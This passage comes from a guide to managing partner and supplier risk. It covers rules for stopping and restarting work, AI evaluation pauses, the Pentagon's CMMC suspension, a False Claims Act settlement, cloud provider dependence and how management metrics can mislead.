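- Only the purchasing manager can stop work for commercial reasons.
- Work restarts when someone outside the team that wants it has seen the evidence of repair.
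- An appeal doesn't delay a stop.

The rule for restarting work will probably be the hardest to follow. Stopping takes one phone call, but a team that has lost two weeks will press to restart quickly, and its manager may be the most senior person in the meeting.

Stopping work can also create a danger. A half-emptied waste tank may be less safe than a full one, so the plan should describe how to leave the work in a safe state. With AI evaluations, the danger is that nobody finds out what the model can do. If the developer suspends the tests but releases the model on schedule, it protects the test network and puts the model's users at risk. The developer should therefore also delay the release until another evaluator has tested the model. Anthropic halted its outside cyber tests for less than six weeks in 2026, a delay that many launch schedules could accommodate.

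### When the partner is the only supplier

Withholding approval is a weak threat if the lead organisation can't do without the partner. The US military faced this problem in July 2026, when it suspended the second phase of its CMMC cybersecurity requirements four months before it was due to begin. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested the policy would drive many businesses out of defence work. Officials were also worried about the cost to small firms, estimated at more than $7 billion.

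In September the department told contracting officers to remove the requirement for outside assessments but keep the self-assessments and the underlying security duties, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The department therefore still requires the same security but has weaker evidence that suppliers provide it. The suppliers' difficulties seem real. The head of a five-person company told Congress that preparing for an assessment, paying the assessor and making repairs would cost just under $200,000. A manufacturer warned that already scarce specialists, such as those who do heat treatment, might not be able to meet the requirements.

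Both witnesses wanted the department to mark more precisely which information needs protection, so that fewer firms and systems would have to meet the full requirements. A lead organisation with only one supplier can likewise limit its requirements to the essential elements. It can also pay to fix the gaps or lend an engineer to write the plan with the supplier. This costs less than losing the supplier, and a small firm may lack a plan because it has nobody who can write one.

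Self-assessments are more credible when false ones have consequences. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a case against two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. The US government alleged that they had claimed payment while lacking required security plans, failing to carry out corrective action plans and submitting inaccurate assessments. The government didn't need to identify a data breach. The companies settled, so these remain allegations. The claims went back to January 2018, and a penalty that comes eight years later may deter some firms but doesn't protect anyone in the meantime.

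The AI developer's cloud provider is the closest it has to a sole supplier, and the provider has sent an undated summary instead of its continuity plan. The developer can't credibly threaten to leave next month, but it can keep a copy of its most important data with another company, practise restoring it, and start moving some work there so that the threat becomes credible by the renewal date in March. Until then, a senior manager should accept the remaining risk in writing every three months.

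A developer may reasonably accept the risk of a provider failing if it would mostly lose its own money and time. But if the failure could cause Category A harm to outsiders and there is no working interim protection, the work should stop even if no other supplier exists, because the people at risk have not agreed to take that risk.

### A few measures for managers

Senior managers need a few figures because they won't read 60 rows of a register every month. But each figure can improve without anyone becoming safer.

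| Measure | How it can mislead | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Class 1 plans that an independent assessor checked in the past year | The team picks the easiest partners, or moves an awkward plan to Class 2 | Names of the unchecked plans, and any changes of class |
| Age of open serious gaps | New gaps lower the average, and reopening a gap under a new number resets its age | Age of the oldest gap, counted from its first discovery |
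| Share of sampled closures that were sound | A perfect score may come from a tiny or hand-picked sample | Sample size and how the team chose it |
| Number of extended deadlines | Zero may mean that people miss deadlines without asking | Number of overdue gaps |

The average age of open gaps is particularly misleading. Suppose the developer has two serious gaps, each 200 days old. An assessor then finds eight more, and ten days later nobody has closed any of them. The average age has fallen from 200 days to 50, although the developer now has five times as many serious gaps.

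With three assessments a year, the first measure would be three out of nine, or 33 percent. The team could reach a target of 100 percent only by making each assessment much shorter or doing less of its other work. A better target would be that no Class 1 plan goes more than three years without an assessment.
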